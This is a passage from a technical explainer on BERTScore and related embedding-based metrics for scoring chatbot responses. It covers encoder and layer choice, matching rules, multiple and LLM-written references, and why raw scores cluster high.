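The BERTScore paper also reports how often the metric and the human scores agreed on the best system in repeated draws of 100 artificial systems. From German to English, F1 picked the winner 82.4 per cent of the time and BLEU 80.3 per cent. From English to Turkish, F1 picked it only 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing, even though its correlation with the human scores on the artificial systems was 0.910. A high system-level correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the metric can choose among the leading systems.

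Individual sentences show where the gain over BLEU comes from. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations from an earlier WMT dataset by their similarity to the reference. One reference was "Hewlett-Packard to cut up to 30,000 jobs", and in the candidate the company "will reduce jobs up to 30.000". This pair ranked 119th in human judgments, 39th by BERTScore and 441st by BLEU. But BERTScore can miss a paraphrase. For the reference "There are, indeed, multiple variables at play", the candidate was "In fact, several variables play a role." That pair ranked 30th in human judgments but 446th by BERTScore, not far from its 552nd place by BLEU.

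### The original test on image captions

The second test used 12 systems from the 2015 COCO Captioning Challenge, a competition to describe photographs. Each photograph had about five reference captions, and Zhang and colleagues kept the candidate's highest score against any of them. They compared the systems' average scores with two human measures: the percentage of captions that people judged at least as good as a human caption, and the percentage that people could not tell from a human one. The Pearson correlations were:

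| Metric | At least as good as human | Indistinguishable from human |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore recall with IDF | 0.917 | 0.889 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.888 | 0.863 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.322 | 0.350 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.105 | −0.041 |
| METEOR | 0.606 | 0.594 |
| BLEU | −0.019 | −0.005 |

Recall did very well and precision was useless. One likely reason is that vague captions can get high precision. "A man in a room" matches parts of many human captions but leaves out most of what makes a description good. F1, which combines the two scores, did worse than METEOR. Zhang and colleagues still recommend F1 for general use because it was the most reliable of the three on translation. This advice may not carry over to chatbots, so anyone scoring one should look at all three scores.

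With only twelve systems, the standard formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval gives wide ranges, about 0.64 to 0.97 for recall and −0.64 to 0.50 for precision. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between recall and precision is probably real, but the exact values are unreliable.

The human judgments and the metric scores also came from captions of different photographs. According to *SPICE* (2016), which introduced another caption metric, the organisers had people compare captions for 1,000 photographs from the competition's test set. *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (2018), whose set-up Zhang and colleagues followed, had no access to the reference captions for that set. It instead calculated the metrics on a separate validation set, for which 12 of the 15 teams had submitted captions. This is reasonable for comparing whole systems, since each should perform about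 equally well on both sets, but it gives no evidence that BERTScore can tell a good caption from a bad one for the same photograph.

### Why these results may not carry over to chatbots

Neither test involved conversation, where the one-to-many problem is worse. Every correct translation of the Hewlett-Packard headline must mention the company, the cuts and the number of jobs. If a friend mentions the same news in a chat, "Does your sister still work there?" and "I saw that coming" are both good replies, yet they have almost nothing in common. Captions fall in between, because a writer must describe the photograph truthfully but can choose which details to mention.

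The human ratings also differ. Zhang and colleagues describe the WMT18 sentence scores as scores for reference-candidate pairs, which is close to what BERTScore measures. A metric can therefore agree well with those scores but poorly with ratings by people who judge a reply against the conversation.

Before BERTScore existed, *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) argued that word-counting metrics borrowed from translation would measure a chatbot's performance accurately only if they had many acceptable responses for each context. BERTScore should need fewer, because one reference can match many paraphrases, but it still needs a separate reference for each reply with a different meaning.

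## Choosing the encoder, the layer and the matching rule

BERTScore works with many encoders, and its scores depend on the encoder, the layer that supplies the vectors and the rule for matching tokens. Zhang and colleagues chose all three using translation data, so their defaults may not suit a chatbot.

### The layer

BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, has 12 layers, while RoBERTa-large and XLNet-large have 24 each. To choose a default layer for each encoder, Zhang and colleagues calculated F1 from every layer and compared it with human ratings of single sentences from WMT16, the 2016 edition of the translation conference. They chose the layer with the highest Pearson correlation, which was layer 9 for BERT-base, layer 17 for RoBERTa-large and layer 7 for XLNet-large. The correlation consistently dropped in the final layers, perhaps because those layers specialize in the encoder's training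 task, such as predicting missing words.

The layer can change which chatbot comes out ahead. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Cue-word Driven Neural Response Generation with a Shrinking Vocabulary*, scored chatbots on posts from the Chinese site Weibo, using the last four layers of a Chinese BERT. Two of their systems had these scores, multiplied by 100:

| Chatbot | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Human rating |
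|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline that reranks its replies to avoid vague ones | 59.41 | 64.64 | 68.28 | 62.24 | 0.58 |
| Wang and colleagues' basic model | 59.51 | 64.69 | 68.19 | 62.60 | 0.67 |

The human rating averages how sensible and how specific the replies were. The baseline scores higher than the other chatbot only at layer 11. Moving from layer 9 to layer 11 raises both chatbots' scores by nearly 9 points, while the gap between them is never more than 0.36 points.

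Nobody can tell in advance which layer will work best. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares people's choices between two speech transcripts with BERTScores calculated at every layer of several French encoders and multilingual generative models. Scores from the middle layers often matched people's choices best, but for several models the last layer's scores did.

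A developer who has human ratings of chatbot responses can repeat the search on them, and the BERTScore software includes a script for choosing the layer. The final check needs different responses, because the best of 24 layers will look good partly by chance, especially on a small set.

### The encoder

Zhang and colleagues tried twelve encoders and recommended RoBERTa-large for English. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances*, tested how much the encoder matters for chatbots. They calculated BERTScore with BERT-base and with RoBERTa-base on six sets of rated responses, and measured system-level correlations with the ratings of overall quality:

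| Dataset | Spearman, BERT | Spearman, RoBERTa | Pearson, BERT | Pearson, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily(H) | 0.137 | 0.855 | 0.082 | 0.857 |
| Empathetic | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.077 | 0.697 |
| Convai2 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.817 | 0.939 |
| Persona(M) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.590 | 0.517 |
| Daily(Z) | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.883 | 0.860 |
| Persona(Z) | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.961 | 0.918 |

On Daily(H), changing the encoder took BERTScore from nearly useless to good. With BERT, it did much worse there than Greedy Matching with static vectors, which had a Spearman correlation of 0.855 and a Pearson correlation of 0.764.

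The size of that jump is very uncertain. Xiang and colleagues list two chatbots for Daily(H), but two can only give a correlation of 1 or −1. The real number was probably eleven, the smallest that could produce nearly all the Spearman values in that column if no chatbots tied. With eleven chatbots, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the Pearson correlation would run from about −0.54 to 0.65 for BERT and from 0.53 to 0.96 for RoBERTa.

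RoBERTa did better on Daily(H), but BERT did slightly better on Daily(Z). Both datasets use conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English dialogues, so the kind of conversation can't explain the difference by itself. The chatbots, the raters and chance could all have contributed. Larger versions of the encoders did no better on average than the base versions. It seems sensible to score the responses with at least two encoders, and to distrust a ranking of chatbots that changes between them.

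The software still defaults to RoBERTa-large for English. It uses SciBERT for scientific English, separate BERT models for Chinese and Turkish, and multilingual BERT for other languages. Zhang and colleagues warn that multilingual BERT is less stable for languages with little training text. Their software supports about 130 encoders, and its documentation, *bert-score 0.3.13* (2023), recommends replacing the English default with DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI, whose scores agreed better with the WMT16 ratings.

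Only some researchers have followed that advice. *AcademicEval* (2025), a benchmark for academic writing tasks, uses the DeBERTa encoder, while *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI-assisted peer review, uses RoBERTa-large. Either encoder is defensible for scoring a chatbot, because the evidence for DeBERTa comes from translation.

Newer and larger models don't guarantee better scores. In Bañeras-Roux and colleagues' test, the best BERTScores came from Sentence-CamemBERT-large, a French encoder, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger model that did about equally well. Both had extra training to represent whole sentences, but the same kind of training made a smaller French encoder worse.

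In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored human-labelled, AI-written code comments in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. The standard neural metrics often failed to separate correct comments from incorrect ones, or even from random noise. Newer multilingual encoders didn't solve this, and neither did encoders built for a particular language or for code. A metric used to score a multilingual chatbot therefore needs to be checked in each language.

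### Greedy or optimal matching

Greedy matching lets several tokens share the same match. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, limit this sharing with optimal transport. Each text has a total weight of 1, divided among its tokens. The program moves all the weight from one text to the other as cheaply as possible, and the cost of each move is the amount of weight times the distance between the two tokens' vectors:

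$$\min_{F \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\, d_{ij} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_j F_{ij} = a_i, \quad \sum_i F_{ij} = b_j$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the weights of reference token $i$ and candidate token $j$, $d_{ij}$ is their distance, and $F_{ij}$ is the weight that moves between them. Under the constraints, each token sends or receives exactly its own weight. Zhao and colleagues set the weights by IDF, but equal weights are enough to illustrate the method. For vectors of length 1, the distance is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$, so a higher cosine means a shorter distance.

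Suppose the reference has the words "tea" and "coffee", the candidate has "coffee" and "Tuesday", and each word has a weight of one half. With invented cosines, the distances are:

| Pair (reference, candidate) | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| tea, coffee | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| tea, Tuesday | 0.3 | 1.18 |
| coffee, coffee | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| coffee, Tuesday | 0.2 | 1.26 |

In greedy matching, both reference words match the candidate's "coffee", so recall is (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85. In optimal transport, the candidate's "coffee" can receive only half the total weight. The plan with the smallest weighted distance pairs the two copies of "coffee" and pairs "tea" with "Tuesday", for a total of 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 1.18 = 0.82. The other one-to-one pairing totals 0.95. The average cosine of the chosen pairs is 0.60, much lower than greedy recall.

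If the candidate had three words of equal weight, each could receive only one third, so at least one reference word would have to split its weight across more than one candidate word. Extra content in a candidate always takes up some of the weight.

BERTScore's F1 already accounts for much of this. "Tuesday" has no good match in the reference, so greedy precision is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.60 and F1 is 0.70. This may be why the two rules performed so similarly when Zhao and colleagues compared them using the same BERT layer on translations from four languages into English. Pearson correlations ranged from 0.655 to 0.821 for BERTScore's F1 and from 0.651 to 0.823 for optimal transport.

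MoverScore differs from BERTScore in other ways too. It combines vectors from BERT's last five layers, and it ignores punctuation and all but the first piece of a split word. It also uses a BERT model with extra training on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that people labelled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither.

Zhang and colleagues added these features one at a time under both matching rules, using translations from seven languages into English. The average Pearson correlations with the human ratings were:

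| Set-up | Optimal transport | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 0.698 | 0.717 |
| All of MoverScore's additions | 0.737 | 0.739 |

MoverScore's advantage therefore came from its additions. When Zhang and colleagues added only the MultiNLI training to an otherwise fixed set-up, F1 improved for all seven languages, by 0.015 on average. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*. With the same BERT model, BERTScore and MoverScore both had an average correlation of 0.718 on the 2017 translation data, and MultiNLI training raised MoverScore's correlation to 0.737.

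Neither rule did well on dialogue. Zhao and colleagues tested both on two datasets of sentences that dialogue systems produced about restaurants and hotels, which people had rated for how informative they were. On one dataset, a version of MoverScore reached a Spearman correlation of 0.298 with the ratings, against 0.267 for BERTScore. On the other, their best results were 0.207 and 0.163. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the encoders represent names and numbers poorly, which would matter for any chatbot that gives out addresses or prices.

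With so little difference in accuracy, greedy matching is the more practical choice. It is simpler, and it gives recall and precision separately.

### One vector for the whole response

A sentence encoder avoids matching by turning each response into a single vector. The score is the cosine of the two vectors. Averaging the outputs of an ordinary BERT also gives a single vector, but it works badly. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tested this method on seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. Its average Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.548, below the 0.613 for averages of static GloVe vectors.

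Sentence-BERT keeps the average but trains BERT to make it useful. Two copies of the same network each read one sentence of a pair and average its token vectors. A small classifier then uses the two averages to predict whether the sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the classifier's errors, which makes the averages reflect meaning better. Reimers and Gurevych trained on about a million labelled pairs, including those in MultiNLI. They then discarded the classifier and compared new sentences by the cosine between their averages, which raised the mean correlation to 0.749.

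They also trained a version by contrast. Each training example has an anchor sentence $a$, a related sentence $p$ and an unrelated one $n$, with vectors $s_a$, $s_p$ and $s_n$. The training reduces the loss

$$\max\left(\|s_a - s_p\| - \|s_a - s_n\| + 1,\; 0\right)$$

The loss reaches zero once the unrelated sentence is at least 1 further from the anchor than the related one. If the related sentence is at distance 0.6 and the unrelated one at 0.9, the loss is 0.7, and training continues to pull the related sentence closer and push the other away.

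What the cosine measures then depends on how the examples were chosen. In this experiment, related sentences came from the same section of a Wikipedia article and unrelated ones from another section, so "Arnold joined the BBC Radio Drama Company in 1988" counted as related to a sentence about Arnold gaining media attention in 2012. A chatbot developer who used such an encoder would measure closeness of topic more than agreement in meaning.

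A single vector can also lose detail. Reimers and Gurevych tested this with arguments from online debates, where two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims for similar reasons. On topics in the training data, Sentence-BERT's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.741, close to the 0.748 for a BERT model that read both arguments together. On a topic outside the training data, the correlations fell to 0.507 for Sentence-BERT and 0.572 for the BERT model. Reimers and Gurevych suggest that reading both texts together lets a model compare them word by word, which separate vectors don't allow.

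Bañeras-Roux and colleagues scored the French transcripts using the cosine between averaged token vectors from Sentence-CamemBERT-large. Where all the annotators agreed on the better transcript, this method identified it 90 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the version without sentence training and 77 per cent for counting wrong characters. But a transcript has only one correct wording, so this task doesn't have the one-to-many problem of scoring chatbot responses.

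The method of combining token vectors also matters. With Qwen3-8B, a generative model, averaging the token vectors gave 85 per cent agreement with people, while using the last token's vector gave only 75 per cent. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the two methods were almost equal, at 89 and 88 per cent.

Since the methods measure different things, researchers often report them together. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) scores generated answers with both BERTScore and a sentence encoder. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) adds MoverScore for long answers to German law questions.

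### Long responses and tokenization

BERT and RoBERTa have a 510-token limit, so a false claim near the end of a long response may be cut off and not affect the score. The limit also applies to the reference, so a candidate can lose precision for including something that appears only in the part of the reference the program cuts off.

Programs handle the token limit differently. Lightning AI's version of BERTScore, for example, has a truncation setting that is off by default. Sentence encoders also have token limits, so with either method it is worth counting tokens before scoring and reporting how many responses were too long.

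One solution is to use an encoder that accepts more text, such as XLNet, which Zhang and colleagues suggest. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, uses ModernBERT and divides very long texts into windows of up to 8,190 tokens, plus two markers. Neighbouring windows overlap by 1,024 tokens. The first half of the overlap takes its vectors from the earlier window and the second half from the later one. In a text of 12,000 tokens, the first 7,678 would therefore get their vectors from the first window and the rest from the second. Matching then covers the full texts, so a token near the start of the candidate can match one near the end of the reference. Scoring each pair of windows separately would miss that match.

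Tokenization can change the score even for short responses. Hugging Face's library, which supplies the encoders, has a standard and a "fast" tokenizer for many models, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the two tokenizers give different scores. Chen and colleagues tested other ways of preparing the text and found that removing stopwords had the largest effect, usually lowering agreement with human ratings. For MoverScore, the treatment of split words mattered most in languages such as Turkish and Russian, where words take many endings.

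### Running cost and reporting

BERTScore is slower than counting words but still fast. On a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017, Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translations in 15.6 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for BLEU. At that rate, a thousand responses would take about five seconds. The default English encoder takes up over 1.4 GB of storage, according to Hugging Face. Sentence encoders save the most time when there are many comparisons. Reimers and Gurevych estimated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would take 65 hours if BERT had to read every pair together, but about 5 seconds with Sentence-BERT.

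BERTScore is also easy to reproduce if researchers report the settings. Using Zhang and colleagues' code and data, Chen and colleagues got an average correlation of 0.354 on translations into English, compared with the published 0.353. MoverScore's creators had not released all their evaluation scripts, and Chen and colleagues' results for it on image captions were about 0.1 lower than published.

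Zhang and colleagues' software prints a code that gives the encoder, the layer, whether IDF weighting was on, the versions of the software and of Hugging Face's library, and whether the program rescaled the scores. With the default English settings, the code begins "roberta-large_L17_no-idf". Leaving out just the rescaling setting could mislead readers badly, because in the software's own example, the same texts have an F1 of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it.

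Researchers need to report the layer as well as the encoder, because users can change the layer. An example on Hugging Face's page uses layer 5 of BERT-base, although Zhang and colleagues recommend layer 9. The code also leaves out some choices, so researchers need to state separately how they cleaned the text, what they did with long responses, how many references they used, and whether the result is precision, recall or F1. If they used IDF weighting, they also need to say which texts the word counts came from.

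## Collecting and combining reference responses

The easiest reference to get is the reply that came next in a recorded conversation, but each context has only one such reply. Collecting several references per context makes a good candidate response more likely to match one of them.

### Where references come from

Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, paid crowd workers to write extra references. From each of the 1,000 test conversations in DailyDialog, they made one context ending at each turn except the last, for a total of 6,740 contexts. For each context, a worker wrote four different replies. In a check on 100 contexts, raters found 92 per cent of the sampled new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95 per cent of the original ones.

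In one of these contexts, a caller tells an emergency operator about a break-in. The original reference is "When was this break-in?", but "Is anyone hurt or injured?" and "I will send someone right away" are equally good replies, and the three have little in common.

Sai and colleagues built a larger collection, DailyDialog++, with five extra references for each of 19,071 contexts. Two or three annotators wrote the references for each context, with instructions to avoid short generic replies such as "Okay" and to write at least 8 to 10 words. Other annotators checked the results. The length rule makes the references more informative, but it may leave none close to "Sure" when that is the natural reply.

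Researchers can also search for existing replies. Early chatbot researchers retrieved Twitter replies to similar messages and had people rate them. Gupta and colleagues object that replies collected this way don't reflect the natural variety of replies to one context. Forums have multiple real replies to the same post, and the RECOM dataset uses Reddit replies as references. However, Sai and colleagues say that references collected automatically from Reddit may be noisy.

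Writing references is expensive. Four replies for each of 6,740 contexts come to nearly 27,000 replies. The same workers could rate a chatbot's responses directly, but only the references could be reused to evaluate the next chatbot. Gupta and colleagues suggest collecting more references for contexts with many possible answers, such as "What did you do yesterday?", than for those with few, such as "Would you like to dance?"

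### Maximum, mean and other rules

A metric $d$ gives one score for each reference, and some rule has to turn those scores into a single number. For a candidate $c$ and references $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the two simplest rules are

$$\text{maximum} = \max_i d(c, r_i), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c, r_i)$$

They can rank the same two candidates in opposite orders. Here are some invented scores for the emergency call:

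| Candidate | "When was this break-in?" | "Is anyone hurt or injured?" | "I will send someone right away" | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Has anybody been injured?" | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| "Thank you for telling me about this." | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The maximum measures whether the candidate resembles at least one acceptable reply, so the question about injuries scores higher than the vague reply. The mean measures how close the candidate is to the references as a group. The vague reply has the higher mean because the question about injuries loses points for not also being about the time of the break-in.

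With a sentence encoder it is easy to see what the mean rewards. If all the vectors have length 1, the mean of the cosines is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{r}_i^\top \mathbf{c} = \bar{\mathbf{r}}^\top \mathbf{c}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ is the average of the reference vectors. The best possible candidate therefore points towards that average, which may lie between several good replies without matching any of them.

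Taking the maximum score across references suits the one-to-many problem better than taking the mean. But an extra reference can raise the maximum and never lower it, so scores from test sets with different numbers of references aren't comparable. A single bad reference can also give a bad candidate a high score, while the mean would dilute its effect.

*LLM-Based Multi-Reference Evaluation for Efficient and Robust Assessment of Phrase Break Annotations* (2026) evaluates judgments of where a speaker should pause in a sentence. An answer passes if its highest similarity to any reference exceeds a threshold. A language model generates the references over many runs, and the program keeps only those that appear in more than a tenth of the runs. This filter would be hard to apply to chat, where a model rarely writes the same reply twice, and it might discard the unusual replies that are most important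 to include.

Some metrics have their own rule for combining references. BLEU counts a run of words as matched up to the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference, so a candidate can collect matches from several references. For one version of ROUGE, Sai and colleagues calculated F1 from the highest precision and the highest recall over all references. If a candidate has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 against one reference, and the reverse against another, its F1 is 0.45 against either reference but 0.9 under the combined rule. Rules like these measure whether the references together contain the candidate's material, which is a weaker requirement than resembling one complete reply.

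Several references also make it possible to score the variety of a chatbot's responses. Gupta and colleagues generated several responses to each context, scored each reference against its closest response, and averaged the scores. A chatbot does well on this measure only if its responses cover the range of acceptable replies. When Vector Extrema was used to compute the scores, the measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.21 with human ratings of diversity. The proportion of distinct word pairs in the responses, which is calculated without references, had a correlation of −0.13.

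### How much extra references help

To test the maximum rule on quality, Gupta and colleagues collected five responses to each of 100 contexts, four from chatbots and one from a person. Five crowd workers rated how appropriate each response was, and the researchers dropped the ratings of workers who agreed poorly with the others. They then scored the responses against the original reference alone and against all five references. The turn-level Spearman correlations with the ratings were:

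| Metric | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Greedy Matching | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Embedding Average | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| BLEU, up to two words | 0.03 | 0.21 |

All eleven metrics in the study improved. An exchange in a restaurant shows why. A customer asks for the check, and the chatbot offers to grab it and be right back. Human raters gave this response full marks, but it scores 0.55 on Vector Extrema against the original reference, which is a question about how everything was. One of the new references, "i 'll be right back with it", raises the score to 0.87.

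Even so, the best Spearman correlation in the table, 0.28, is weak and accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the ranks. The word-counting metrics also gained at least as much from the extra references as the embedding metrics did, which narrowed the advantage of using vectors.

The same paper compares the average scores of chatbots and people over the whole test set. With one reference, several metrics scored some chatbots above the human responses. Gupta and colleagues conclude that multiple references consistently put people back on top, but their figures show this only for the word-counting metrics. With multiple references, a simple neural chatbot still scored higher than the human responses on Vector Extrema (0.619 to 0.613) and Greedy Matching (0.765 to 0.756).

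Agreement with the ratings rose steeply as references were added, up to three to five, then rose slowly and levelled off at around eight. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough. But the metrics may instead have reached the limit of what they can measure, in which case agreement would level off even if many good replies were missing from the references.

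### Telling relevant responses from random ones

Sai and colleagues tested whether metrics could tell suitable responses from random ones, and the static metrics did little better than guessing. The test also covered BERTScore and multiple references. Each context had five relevant responses and five from other conversations. The metrics scored each response against one relevant response, or against the four relevant responses left after setting the candidate aside.

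They measured the results partly with point-biserial correlation, which is Pearson correlation when one of the variables has only two values. Here a relevant response counts as 1 and a random one as 0. If $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the average scores of the two groups, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores and $p$ is the proportion of relevant responses, then

$$r_{pb} = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

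With groups of equal size, the square root is 0.5. BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.29 with one reference to 0.39 with four, so the gap between the groups' averages grew from 0.58 to 0.78 standard deviations, which still leaves a great deal of overlap between the groups.

The other measure was accuracy, the percentage of responses that a metric put on the correct side of its cut-off:

| Metric | One reference | Four, mean | Four, maximum |
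|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 63.7 | 69.1 | 68.6 |
| BLEU, single words | 61.3 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| METEOR | 59.8 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| Greedy Matching | 60.0 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| Vector Extrema | 59.2 | 63.7 | 63.9 |
| Embedding Average | 61.3 | 61.6 | 62.7 |

With several references, BERTScore did about as well as counting single words, and BLEU's own rule did better than either, at 70.4 per cent. Taking the mean or the maximum score made little difference. Perhaps the mean does little harm here because relevant replies to the same context share a topic, while the maximum gives a random response four chances to match by accident.

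DEB, a BERT model that Sai and colleagues trained to judge whether a response follows from its context, reached 88.3 per cent without any reference. The comparison favours DEB because the researchers trained it partly on other contexts from DailyDialog++, with random responses as the wrong answers. But it had already reached 84.2 per cent after training only on Reddit conversations. A perfect judge would score about 97.5 per cent, because people who checked 500 of the random responses confirmed only 95 per cent of them as irrelevant.

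Distinguishing relevant responses from random ones is easier than rating quality. A random response usually comes from a conversation about something else, so recognizing the topic is often enough. The relevant responses all came from people, so the test didn't check whether a metric could separate good replies from mediocre ones. A chatbot's bad replies are more likely to be on topic but dull, contradictory or wrong. BERTScore's 69 per cent is therefore a poor result for a task this easy.

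The annotators also wrote irrelevant responses that borrow words from the context. For example, one response to a conversation about whether someone can do 30 push-ups a minute is "Push up the window and look out for a minute". DEB's accuracy fell to 66.8 per cent when these replaced the random responses, so some of its earlier success came from the random responses being easy to reject. Also training DEB on such responses raised its accuracy to 92.7 per cent.

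### What more references cannot repair

Extra references help when a good response scores low because it differs from the only reference, but not when a bad response scores high because it resembles a good one. If a reference gives a shop's opening time as nine, a response that gives it as ten will still be close to that reference after others are added. Under the maximum rule, adding references also makes a bad response more likely to be close to one of them. Gupta and colleagues note that multiple references raise the scores of dull responses along with the others.

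The calculation still leaves out the context. Suppose the references for an invitation include both an acceptance and a refusal. If a chatbot tells the user it is busy all evening and then accepts the invitation, its response can still match the acceptance perfectly.

For some tasks, people's answers vary too much for a handful of references to cover. *Beyond Imitation* scored reviews of scientific papers with BERTScore, comparing each review with all the available human reviews of the same paper. Even human reviews averaged only about 12 to 18 on a scale with a maximum of 100. Replies in small talk may vary even more, since most people making small talk have less in common than these reviewers, who had read the same paper and had the same task.

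### References written by language models

Language models can now write references at very little cost, either by rewording an existing one or by answering the context afresh.

Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite each reference in ten ways, for example by changing its structure or making it more formal. For Chinese-to-English translation, taking the maximum score across references raised BERTScore's sentence-level Kendall correlation with human ratings from 0.316 to 0.342, while taking the mean raised it only to 0.322. For English to German, the maximum raised it from 0.232 to 0.259 and the mean lowered it to 0.200. The gains shrank as they added more rewrites, and they suggest stopping at about 20. Rewriting suits translation better than chat, where a good response can differ in meaning from the reference. For example, ten versions of "When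 was this break-in?" won't help when the candidate response is a question about injuries.

Newly written responses can add references with different meanings. *DRE* used GPT-4 to write five suitable responses per context for two dialogue datasets that lacked multiple references. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested newly written references on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' responses and pick the better one. With references from five language models, BLEU matched the user's choice 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 65.1 per cent for always choosing the longer response. BERTScore did about as well as BLEU when both used a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

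BLEU's agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. It was above 72 per cent with one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but only 60.9 per cent with one from a very small Qwen model, which was worse than going by length. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references gave only 69.5 per cent, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the responses. Chang and colleagues added the models' references in a fixed order, with Gemini among the first and Claude fourth, so some of the apparent benefit of more references may come from better ones.

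These results are encouraging, but many Chatbot Arena prompts ask for information or a specific piece of work, which constrains the answer more than small talk does. A chatbot may also score well just for writing like the model that supplied the references. It seems wise to use reference writers unrelated to the chatbots under test, ask them for replies of a normal length, and have people check a sample.

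*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) goes further by creating the reference after seeing the candidate. GPT-4 improved each response, and the improved version became its reference. On story endings, BERTScore's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.238 with human references and 0.258 with revised ones. On summaries, it rose from 0.238 to 0.295. Ten rewrites of the human reference did almost as well, with correlations of 0.258 on story endings and 0.281 on summaries. This was even though *RevisEval* averaged the scores across rewrites, which had worked worse for Tang and colleagues.

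When the reference is GPT-4's revision of the response, BERTScore measures how much GPT-4 changed the response, rather than how closely the response resembles what someone else would have said. Most of the judgement therefore happens in the revision. Revised references also make it harder to compare two responses fairly, because a reference made from one of them will naturally resemble that one. *RevisEval* picks one of the two at random for GPT-4 to revise and provides the other as guidance.

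References can also help an LLM judge, a large language model asked to rate or compare responses. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open models on pairs of responses that people had compared. Without a reference, the judges agreed with people 73.7 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 77.7 per cent when the judges were given a reference from GPT-4o and told to choose the response more similar to it, and to 79.1 per cent when they were told to use the reference as a guide while also checking facts and whether the response did what the user asked. Most of the gain therefore came from judging similarity to the reference alone, but these were mainly tasks with clear instructions, where a strong reference shows much of what a good answer must contain. A reference shows very little of what a good story ending must contain,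 and on that task *RevisEval* found that a human reference made GPT-4 a worse judge, lowering its Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.333 to 0.249.

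## Reading a score: baselines, narrow ranges and response length

With RoBERTa-large, the default English encoder, two unrelated sentences usually get a raw BERTScore above 0.8. A note with the BERTScore software gives the usual range for this encoder as 0.85 to 0.95, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad examples get very similar scores. A score of 0.86 is barely better than chance, though it can look like 86 per cent agreement.

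### Why unrelated sentences score so high

Contextual token vectors crowd together in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone and measured anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen words. This average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, an early generative language model, it was about 0.6 in most layers and close to 1 in the last. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair.

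A few entries in the vectors cause most of the crowding. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated how much each entry contributed to the cosine between 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. In the last layer of RoBERTa-base the average cosine was 0.745, compared with 0.13 for word2vec and 0.10 for GloVe. One of RoBERTa's 768 entries contributed 66 per cent of the RoBERTa average, and another contributed 26 per cent.

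For example, the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9 because both have a large first entry. Without that entry, their cosine would be 0. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five entries that contributed most, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of the four models they tested. The picture of a cone can therefore mislead, since the vectors may be well spread out in most of their entries. *IsoScore* (2021) similarly argues that even highly anisotropic vectors need not form a narrow cone.

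Newer encoders can produce vectors that are just as close together. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) compared four Turkish encoders on 400 sentences, averaging the token vectors in each sentence. Random pairs of sentences had a mean cosine of 0.78 with BERTurk, an older model, and between 0.92 and 0.98 with the other three.

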